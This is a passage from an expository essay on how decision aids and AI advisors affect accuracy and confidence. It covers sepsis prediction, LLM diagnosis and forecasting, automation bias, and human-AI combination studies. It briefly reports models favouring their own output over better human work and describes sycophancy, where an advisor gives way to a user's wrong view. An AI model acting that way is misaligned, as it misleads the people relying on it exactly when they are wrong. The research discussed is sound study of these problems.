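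Some of the rigidity came from regulation. Supervisors required banks to base the figure on at least a year of market data, which slowed its response to sudden change. They also required banks to add up the risks of separate categories as if they never offset each other. The overcaution seen in the late 1990s also appeared later. Tran, Gilder and Joseph, in *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, found that the internal models of seven banks tended to overstate Value at Risk between 2001 and 2014. A backtest also evaluates only a given model, so it is little help in judging a bank's switch to a model with lower figures, as JPMorgan made before its "London Whale" losses of 2012.

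A tool can lose accuracy in a new place as well as over time. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems sold a sepsis model with its record-keeping software, which more than half of American hospitals and health systems used. The model computed a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan.

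They first measured how well the scores ranked patients, using the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, and the researchers found 63. They then looked at what would happen if the hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more. The published totals imply these counts:

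| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one who had sepsis. Even this overstates the benefit, because physicians were already giving timely treatment to most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 alerts. The count of 183 is the most useful of these figures for a hospital, because it covers the cases in which staff could have learned something new from an alert. It corresponds to *T* in the earlier comparison of person and tool, the cases that only the tool gets right.

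Much of the gap between 63 percent and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had in effect learned to predict what clinicians had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded scores from after clinicians had acted. Singh called Epic's analysis less relevant to what a hospital needs, but did not call it wrong. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model found areas under the curve ranging from 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing,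 to 83 percent.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital could tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four American health systems. The area under the curve was 82 to 92 percent, and the new version beat the old one at every site. Even after local tuning, sites needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the hospital in Michigan needed to send alerts at a score of 14, while the Emory hospitals in Georgia could wait for a score of 37. A hospital that copied Emory's setting might miss many patients whom a lower setting would catch.

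Alerts were not always more likely to be correct where the model ranked patients better. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, at 92 percent, but only 20 percent of patients with alerts there had sepsis. At the Oregon site the ranking was weaker, at 85 percent, yet 26 percent of patients with alerts had sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Across the four systems, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died.

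### What language models achieve alone

Language models now score far above physicians on some diagnostic tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study the company published in *Science* in October 2026 comparing its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

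This is a more demanding test than an exam question that lists all the relevant findings, because the system had to decide what to ask. But a simulated patient doesn't forget a symptom or misunderstand the question. A gap this wide also leaves a physician little room to improve on the system. If the two err independently on the very hard cases, the system would be right and the physician wrong in about 53 percent of them, and the reverse would be true in about 6 percent. Even a physician who never gave up a right answer for a wrong one would end up below the system's 83 percent by rejecting more than about one in nine of the right answers that only the system had found.

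Much professional work, unlike diagnosis, has no correct answer that a researcher can look up. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that employee standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

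These results come from one organization with its own standards, and another employer might rank the models differently. The kinds of failure may generalize better than the scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, accepted their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a manager who asks a model to choose between its own plan and an employee's may get a biased answer.

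Models also have trouble deciding what a plan should achieve, which is one of the first steps in planning. CPA Practice Advisor's *GenAI Falls Short Unless Humans Intervene, Study Finds* (2025) describes a study of this by Jay Simon and Johannes Ulrich Siebert in the journal *Decision Analysis*. They took six published studies in which professional analysts had written objectives for an organization or a policy, had models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 produce objectives for the same problems, and rated the results on nine criteria. The individual objectives were often reasonable, but the sets left things out, repeated items and mixed means with ends, even when the instructions said not to. In a road-safety plan, for example, fewer deaths is an end and more speed cameras are a means. A planner who scores both will count the same benefit twice and favor the option with more cameras.

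The sets of objectives improved significantly when the researchers combined step-by-step reasoning with a round of expert-style critique and revision. The models were also early by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the shortfall is probably out of date. Ralph Keeney, who pioneered this way of setting objectives, said that two of the AI-produced lists were better than most individuals could create, but that neither was fit for a quality decision analysis. Such a model might therefore help a small firm that has no analyst, but give a firm with a good analyst only a first draft.

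### Calibration, agreement and consistency

A user who cannot check every answer needs to know how far to trust the tool's stated confidence. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, measured this for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They picked 500 random cases, each one stock in one month between 1926 and 2023, and gave the model the stock's monthly returns for the previous ten years. They asked it for the next month's expected return and a range that should contain the true return 80 percent of the time.

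The model's average forecast was 2.0 percent a month, while the histories it had received averaged 1.38 percent and the returns that followed averaged 1.12. Its ranges contained the true return in about 69 percent of cases. A user could have done better by discarding the highest and lowest tenth of the past returns and using the range of the rest, which would have contained the true return 78 percent of the time. As with the banks' models and Dawes's judges, a very simple rule matched or beat a far more elaborate method. People can be much worse than GPT-4o, though. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk by Green, reports an earlier survey of executives in which returns fell within their stated ranges only 36 percent of the time.

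The model also predicted too often that recent trends would continue. In each of 1,283 contests, Chen and colleagues gave it data from the previous twelve weeks for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them by their likely return in the following week. It favored recent winners, but short-term returns in these data tended to reverse, so the stocks it ranked higher tended to do worse. Telling it to reason step by step or to avoid known biases helped only a little. The most effective change was to have it reflect on research about this mistake and then rewrite its own instructions. This reduced the effect by about 30 percent, so the model apparently still showed a bias that it could describe correctly.

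An advisor may also tend to agree with the view its user has stated, which researchers call sycophancy. To measure this, a tester can ask each question twice, once neutrally and once after stating a wrong opinion, and count the right answers that turn wrong. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect this because their questions contain no opinion.

A model that gives way to the user's stated view does its damage when the user is wrong, which is when the user most needs help. Suppose a loan officer is wrong about 300 of 1,000 applications, and a model asked neutrally would be right about 270 of those 300. If the officer states a view first and the model gives way in a third of the 270, it will correct the officer in only 180. Its score on a neutral test of the same 300 applications would still be 90 percent. The officer can avoid some of this by writing down a view before asking and not telling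 the model what it is.

A language model may also lack the consistency that gave formulas part of their advantage over Dawes's judges. Testers can repeat a question to measure how much the model's answers vary, and users can average several numerical answers to reduce the variation. In the earlier example, where random variation made up a third of the variance, averaging five independent answers would raise the correlation with the outcome from 0.41 to about 0.48, close to the 0.50 that the policy alone would achieve.

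Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the answers share. When Chen and colleagues asked for forecasts of the whole stock market, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with GPT-4o's, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had a correlation of 0.67. Both models also extrapolated from recent returns. An investor who consults a second model is therefore not getting a fully independent opinion. The type of chart also affected GPT-4o's forecasts, which were more optimistic when the model was given a chart of a stock's returns than when it was given a chart of the same stock's prices. Two analysts with the same data could thus get different advice because they charted it differently.

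### From the test score to the user

Bean and colleagues found that language models identified medical conditions well when tested alone, but members of the public who used the models did not. The finding challenges the use of a fixed number for the tool's accuracy, *t*, in the formula for assisted accuracy. With an AI advisor, *t* depends on the user, because the user writes the question.

A hypothetical example shows how much a high score can shrink when people use the tool. Suppose a model names the right condition 95 percent of the time when it receives every important symptom, but only 40 percent of the time when one is missing. If 70 percent of users mention every important symptom and the rest leave one out, the model will name the right condition for 78.5 percent of users. Suppose also that it usually lists several possible conditions, and that users pick the right one 60 percent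 of the time when it is listed. Only 47 percent of users will then end up with the right answer. A better model would raise the 95 percent, but most of the loss comes from users leaving out symptoms or picking the wrong condition.

Older tools were less prone to such losses. The sepsis model read its inputs from the hospital's records, and a credit score uses a fixed set of facts, so a nurse or loan officer could not distort the result by describing the case badly. An AI advisor could prevent some of these losses by asking for missing symptoms before it answers, much as MYCIN did.

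Professional training should help users describe a case and recognize a good answer, but it may not be enough. Goh and colleagues found that physicians with access to GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. A hospital choosing an advisor for its nurses would learn more by having some nurses ask it about past cases, in their own words and under normal time pressure, than by giving it the complete case notes.

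## Laboratory experiments on planning and forecasting: what tools do to confidence

A tool can make people more confident in a decision without making the decision better. Researchers tested this by having managers and business students run simulated factories and companies. The simulation recorded what each decision cost, and participants reported how well they thought they had done, so the researchers could compare confidence with actual performance.

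### What-if analysis in a simulated factory

Fred Davis and Jeffrey Kottemann (1994) ran two such experiments, described in *User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness*. Both used production planning, the kind of problem for which Scott Morton had built his model at Westinghouse. A production planner has to balance the cost of storing unsold goods against the cost of running short, and each month's choice limits the next month's options.

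In the first experiment, 45 managers planned production over 24 periods, with and without what-if analysis. Their mean cost was $2.68 million with the tool and $2.87 million without it, a difference of about 7 percent that was not statistically significant. Of the 45 managers, 26 did better with the tool, and a count that high would occur nearly one time in five if the tool had no effect. Yet 39 managers believed it had helped them, so at least 13 were mistaken. Learning their actual results barely changed their minds.

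The tool may have been of some use, since a real saving of 7 percent would be worth having and an experiment with 45 people could easily miss it. But the managers had no good grounds for agreeing almost unanimously that the tool helped.

The second experiment gave 52 MBA students a simple decision rule, whose advice they could see, as an alternative to what-if analysis. Following the rule would have cost $0.47 million. The students' mean costs were $6.6 million, about fourteen times as much. Feedback on their results changed what they believed about the rule but not how much they used it, which suggests that publishing a tool's track record may not cure underreliance this severe.

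Davis, Kotteman and colleagues (1996) note in *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* that people also took significantly longer with what-if analysis than without it. They add that people who overrate a tool may neglect a better one.

### Why trying out plans might inflate confidence

This inflated confidence is usually called the illusion of control, which the psychologist Ellen Langer described in 1975 as an expectation of success higher than the facts warrant. In a game of skill, people who involve themselves more usually do have more control over the result. Langer argued that they carry this expectation over to situations that resemble skilled work but depend partly on chance. For a planner, spending an hour entering twenty production plans into a model resembles skilled work, but it doesn't affect next month's demand.

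What-if analysis may also raise confidence because it displays many possible futures, some of them successes. People tend to judge an event likely if they can easily imagine it, so a planner who has seen several profitable outcomes may think profit more likely. Someone who plans unaided sees no predicted outcomes, and someone who follows a rule might see one.

Davis and colleagues proposed an experiment to separate the two causes, involvement and ease of imagining success, but their paper contains no results. Every participant would see the predicted result of a standard plan and then the inputs for ten other plans. Half would type these inputs into the model themselves, and half would only read them. Within each half, some would see the model's predictions for the ten plans and others would not. If confidence rose among those who typed, whether or not they saw predictions, involvement would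 be the cause. If it rose among those who saw predictions without typing, the cause would be ease of imagining success.

A manager can ask an AI advisor for twenty scenarios in one sentence, which removes nearly all the typing but displays more outcomes, so it matters which of the two inflates confidence. If typing does, an AI advisor should do less harm than a spreadsheet, whose builders tend to be overconfident about their own work. If the displayed outcomes do, the advisor should do more harm, and asking it for several ways the plan could fail would be a sensible remedy. The prediction is less clear when a manager argues with the advisor for half an hour, because that is also a form of involvement.

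### Better decisions, with and without the feeling of having made them

In *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, Sharda, Barr and McDonnell report a more favorable result from an eight-week business game. Student teams with a decision support system made significantly better decisions overall than teams without one. The assisted teams took longer at first, but decision times converged after the third week. They also said they examined more alternatives and felt more confident, but neither difference was statistically significant.

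Their result is nearly the reverse of Davis and Kottemann's, with a clear gain in performance and no clear gain in confidence. But all the teams with the system came from one section of a business strategy course and all the others from another, so some of the performance gain could reflect a difference between the two classes.

A business game also rewards whatever its designers think is good management. *How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues, 2001) avoided this by using two problems that real companies had solved with the help of models, with known results in the market. Working in 56 pairs, 112 MBA students tackled both problems. All the pairs had the same data in Excel, and for each problem half of them also had a version of the company's model.

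One problem came from Syntex, a drug maker that in 1982 had 430 sales representatives and planned to add 40 a year, divided among its seven products in the same proportions as before. The company had reason to think it was under-promoting a newer drug, Naprosyn. It estimated that increasing Naprosyn's representatives from about 97 to 145 would raise the drug's sales by 26 percent. With base sales of $214.4 million and a 70 percent margin, that would add about $39 million, while the extra representatives would cost about $3 million. The model searched for the best allocation across all seven products and displayed the expected profit.

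The other problem came from ABB Electric, which had to choose 20 of 88 customers for an extra marketing effort. A sales manager in the case urged the students to go after the biggest contracts. The model estimated how likely each customer was to buy from each of four suppliers, so a pair of students could identify undecided customers, whom marketing might sway. But it did not recommend which customers to choose or predict revenue.

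Pairs with a model did significantly better on both problems. On the Syntex problem, they were also more satisfied with their decisions and found the software more useful than the other pairs did. On the ABB problem, however, the model made no significant difference to either rating, and students without it reported learning slightly more. The later journal article, *DSS effectiveness in marketing resource allocation decisions* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues, 2004), also concludes that good models improve decisions without necessarily improving users' opinion of those decisions.

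Three senior academics then scored the pairs' written recommendations without knowing who had used a model. Their scores did not distinguish the assisted pairs from the rest. The best predictor of a high score was the number of words in the justification, and on the Syntex problem the pairs with the model tended to write less. This is a problem for executives who judge plans from the report alone. Language models probably make it worse, because they can write a long justification for any plan in seconds, so length no longer shows even that someone put in effort.

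The researchers scored the Syntex plans with the same sales estimates that the model used, so a pair that accepted the model's recommendation was almost bound to score well. They defend this choice by pointing out that Syntex's actual sales over the next three years closely matched the estimates. That defense is fair, but it means the experiment measured the benefit of following a model already known to be good. Both models also came from work that won a prize for management science, so a firm that buys an ordinary tool should expect a smaller benefit.

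### Why the early results were mixed

Of the eleven earlier experiments that Sharda and colleagues reviewed, Lilien and colleagues counted six in which performance improved with a tool, four in which it did not change and one in which it got worse. Some of this variation must be due to chance, because many of the experiments had few participants, but the tools also did different jobs.

What-if analysis evaluates only the plans that its user thinks of. If one plan in a hundred is good and a planner tries twenty at random, the chance that at least one is good is about 18 percent. Real planners do better than random search, but the tool doesn't help them choose what to try. The Syntex model searched for good plans itself, and the rule that Davis and Kottemann's students neglected did the same in effect. It isn't surprising that tools which find good plans improve results more reliably than tools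 which only evaluate them.

The comparison groups differed too. *The Impact of Decision Support Systems* (1989) reports another business game, in which a decision support system produced no significant gain in financial performance, satisfaction or confidence. In a sequel, *The Impact of Decision Support Systems On The Effectiveness Of Small Group Decisions - Revisited*, teams with two of the system's production modules had lower manufacturing costs, but only in the second year of play. The researchers learned from questioning the students afterwards that two of the teams without the system had built their own informal tools outside the laboratory.

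The delayed gain in the sequel is consistent with Sharda's experiment, where decision times converged after the third week. People need practice before a tool helps them, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon mostly measures beginners. Practice can't be the whole explanation, since the Syntex and ABB pairs improved within a single three-hour session, though their models were much more specialized.

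Users seem to have judged the tools by things other than results. Among the MBA pairs, satisfaction was higher when the partners thought their discussion had been good. Lilien and colleagues suggest that users rated the Syntex model higher because it gave them feedback, in the form of a specific recommendation and a projected profit. If they are right, a tool that displays a confident projection will please its users whether or not the projection is sound. Satisfaction surveys would then be a poor way to choose between tools, including AI advisors, which nearly always offer a specific recommendation.

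### Executives, ChatGPT and one share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from colleagues in an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. The share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had risen steeply. Participants looked at a recent chart of the price, and each privately forecast what it would be in one month. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone, and asked for a revised forecast.

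Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the forecasts revised after consulting ChatGPT were less accurate than the same executives' first forecasts, whereas discussion with colleagues had improved accuracy.

The finding about accuracy is much weaker than the number of participants suggests, because they all forecast the same price on the same day. If both groups had started from an average forecast of $140, the ChatGPT group would have moved to $145.11 and the discussion group to $137.80. The ChatGPT group's average would then have been closer to any actual price above about $141.50. A single good month for Nvidia could therefore have reversed the finding. To show that consulting ChatGPT makes forecasts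 worse, the experiment would need to cover many stocks over many months.

The finding about optimism is more reliable. It doesn't depend on what the share price did, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much at the start. It is also consistent with Chen and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o alone, in which the model's forecasts were too high on average and gave too much weight to recent trends. The model that the executives used had no current market data, so it had little to base a forecast on except the past rise. An advisor with live data and recent news might have given more cautious advice.

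The researchers counted how many people gave forecasts with decimals, such as $141.37 instead of $141, and treated this precision as a sign of overconfidence. It became more common after consultation with ChatGPT and less common after discussion. This measure is doubtful because a person who copies a figure from the screen will copy its decimals too, without necessarily feeling surer of it. It would have been better to ask each executive for a range with a 90 percent chance of containing the price, though with only one share even that would not have measured calibration properly.

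The experiment also had no group that reconsidered alone, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from ChatGPT and how much from colleagues who urged caution. Colleagues don't always make people more cautious. Lilien et al. cite Heath and Gonzalez (1995), *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence but Not Decision Quality*.

### When an answer is always available

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people who don't know the answer to a question are less likely to say so when they have an AI advisor. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

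The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would get nearly all of them wrong. This was a good choice because a person who stops saying "I don't know" may be making sensible use of an advisor that is usually right, whereas the same change reduces accuracy when the advisor is usually wrong.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a replication, everyone who asked for advice received one of the model's saved wrong answers. People without the AI declined 44 percent of the questions, and people with access to it declined 3 percent. The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for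 declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: advice on request, payment rule repeated at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: advice on request, payment rule repeated at each question | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
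| 4: advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The share of right answers was lower with the AI in every row of the table, and lower by more than half where no money was at stake, so some people must have dropped an answer they knew or could have worked out. If the AI had only filled gaps, people would have replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers but kept the right answers they would have given anyway.

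Only the second experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 among people without the AI and 75.9 among people with it. With money at stake, the figures were 37.7 and 73.5. If the scale is read as a percentage chance of being right, people without the AI were quite well calibrated, at about 30 percent confidence and 28 percent accuracy, while people with it were overconfident by some 66 percentage points. That reading may be too literal, because the question asked how confident participants were without mentioning percentages, but the gap is too large for any plausible reading of the scale to eliminate.

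When participants in the second experiment could lose money, they asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 when they could not, and they got more answers right. Judging from the published averages, people with the AI still lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without it. Declining every question would have cost nothing. Payments raised people's willingness to decline by a few points at most when the AI was present, and by similarly modest amounts when it was absent. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken this effect, but it did not.

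These experiments cannot show whether an AI advisor improves decisions on balance, because the researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. They also tried three stronger, current models, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. It is also unclear whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the advice is usually good, or when a mistake could lose them a job instead of ten cents. People also defer to wrong advice about medical cases, so the behavior is not limited to film trivia.

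The fourth experiment bears on the old explanation based on active involvement. Its participants received advice without asking for it, and they declined to answer about as rarely as people who had requested it. People can therefore answer when they should not even without active involvement. The experiment did not measure confidence, so it remains unknown whether involvement increases it.

### Advice that contradicts a stated view

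An experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in the journal *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026, had the opposite result for confidence. According to *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026), each of 440 participants had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. Participants then predicted how much the other player had given in return and rated their confidence in the prediction. Next they saw an estimate labeled as coming from an AI, made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

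The researchers, not an AI, set the estimate above or below each participant's own prediction so that it always disagreed. Participants were less confident afterwards, and confidence fell more among those who rejected the advice than among those who accepted it. People could therefore keep their answer and still become less sure of it, which researchers would miss if they only counted how many people adopted the advice.

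Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48 percent of those with low confidence moved toward the advice, compared with 14 percent of those with high confidence. Confidence made less difference among participants who judged their own accuracy badly. This fits the account in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, in which people weigh their confidence in a system against their confidence in themselves. On that account, people whose self-confidence is misplaced will resist advice at the wrong times.

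The main weakness is that every participant received advice. Confidence might have fallen anyway, because being asked to reconsider a guess can be unsettling. A group that made two predictions with no advice in between would have shown how much of the fall was due to the supposed AI.

Differences in the participants' situations may explain why the two results seem contradictory. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had talked to the person whose behavior they were predicting, and had recorded a numerical prediction before they saw a different one. Most of the film questions concerned details that people had never noticed or had long forgotten. The AI's answers did not contradict anything these participants had said, and often did not contradict anything they believed. Disagreement with a recorded view may therefore lower confidence, while an answer that fills a gap in someone's knowledge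 may raise it.

The executives fit this explanation too, although they had recorded a forecast first. They had just looked at a steeply rising chart, and ChatGPT's advice mostly extended the rise. Many of them probably saw the advice as supporting their view with additional detail.

If this is right, both effects could occur in the same office. A hypothetical advisor might contradict its users on 20 percent of questions, lowering their confidence by 10 points each time, and agree with them or fill a gap on the other 80 percent, raising their confidence by 15 points each time. Average confidence would then rise by 10 points. A sycophantic advisor would raise it further because it would avoid most of the contradictions.

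Other differences between the studies could also be the cause. Marcoccia's team compared separate groups of people, while Soleimanof and Neufeld compared the same people before and after. The film answers were sentences from a real language model, and these may persuade people more than a bare monetary estimate does.

A single experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Participants would all answer the same questions, including some on topics people know something about, and half would write down an answer first. Each participant would then randomly receive correct advice, wrong advice or no advice, and would state the percentage chance that their final answer was right. If the disagreement explanation is correct, wrong advice should lower confidence among people who had written down a different answer and raise it among those who had written nothing. If confidence rose in both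 groups, the fall that Soleimanof and Neufeld observed would more likely have come from their scripted estimates or from asking people twice.

Such an experiment should also include accurate advice, because the value of a change in confidence depends on whether the forecast is right. A planner who becomes less sure of a wrong forecast is better calibrated, but may abandon a right forecast after the same loss of confidence. The scripted estimates in the money game could not help participants tell right forecasts from wrong ones, since the researchers had chosen them only to disagree.

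## Experiments on following right and wrong advice

Researchers test whether people can tell right advice from wrong by choosing tasks with known answers, planting mistakes in the advice and counting how often people follow it. Psychologists studying aircraft automation used this method long before people could consult language models.

### Missed alarms and false ones

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong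 but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid was correct on 88 of 100 events. On six others it gave no message when the student should have acted, and on another six it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. A person who misses an event because the aid gave no message makes an error of omission, and a person who follows a wrong message makes an error of commission. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency behind both, which is to follow automated advice, or its silence, in place of one's own checking. The published averages imply these results:

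| Type of event | Number of events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong message | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent. Those with the aid followed 65 percent of its wrong messages. They did better overall because they handled about eleven more events correctly where the aid was correct and about six fewer where it was not. If students had relied on it in the same way, an aid that failed on about a fifth of events would have brought no gain. The total they handled correctly was almost exactly the 88 events that the aid got right by itself, so they added very little to it.

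These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. People may therefore fail to check a tool even when they underestimate its reliability.

Professional pilots made the same mistake in a flight simulator. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. The pilots later said on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

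*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concludes that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, that this affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not fix it. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the software than without it.

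Errors of omission may be the more serious problem with an AI advisor. If a loan officer asks for the main risks in an application and receives four well-argued paragraphs, nothing in them indicates that a fifth risk is missing. The officer could find it only by reading the file as if the advisor had said nothing.

In a further experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for response time or for following the target did not help. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose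 aid was right 80 percent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. An organization that judges its staff mainly by the number of cases they complete is therefore unlikely to get the same benefit.

### When people reject a better tool

Other experiments have found the opposite tendency, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015. Their participants could tie their pay to either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. In 2019, however, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation". People gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference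 weakened when the alternative was their own judgment, and among people with forecasting experience.

These findings are compatible because they come from different situations. Appreciation appears when people know little about a tool's record and compare the tool with another advisor. Aversion appears when they have seen the tool make mistakes and can choose whether to use it. Automation bias appears when the tool is already running, people have other work to do, and noticing a mistake would take effort. Users never discover many errors of omission, so those errors give them no reason to become averse to the tool.

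People's reactions to an AI advisor should therefore depend on how visible its mistakes are as well as how common they are. A planner who catches a model in a silly arithmetic mistake may stop using it for calculations it nearly always gets right, while still accepting market analyses with much worse mistakes that nobody has noticed.

### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, a comparison most studies lack. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result to a common measure, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is medium.

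| Person with AI, compared with | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two, when choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of the two, when creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
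| Better of the two, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People clearly did better with AI than without it, but contrary to the founders' assumption, a person and an AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. On creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the pair did better on average than either alone, but that result rests on only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance. The difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

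Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that shows the importance of relative skill. The experiments used the same procedure, pool of participants and level of AI accuracy for several tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both in detecting fake hotel reviews and in identifying birds. People detecting fake reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which in the terms of the reliance formula means that they adopt right advice much more often than wrong advice.

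This explanation is plausible, but part of the pattern would appear without it, because when the AI is much better than the person, there are few cases that only the person gets right. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been inflated by chance.

The experiments mostly predate capable language models. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments provide little evidence about other ways of sharing the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average effect was positive but far from statistically significant. Still, models are now better than people at many more tasks than in 2023, so more decisions fall into the group where Vaccaro and colleagues found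 losses.

### Physicians and planted errors

The first well-known trial of a language model in diagnosis fits that group. Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The model is now obsolete, but the trial showed that physicians could have access to good answers and gain almost nothing from them.

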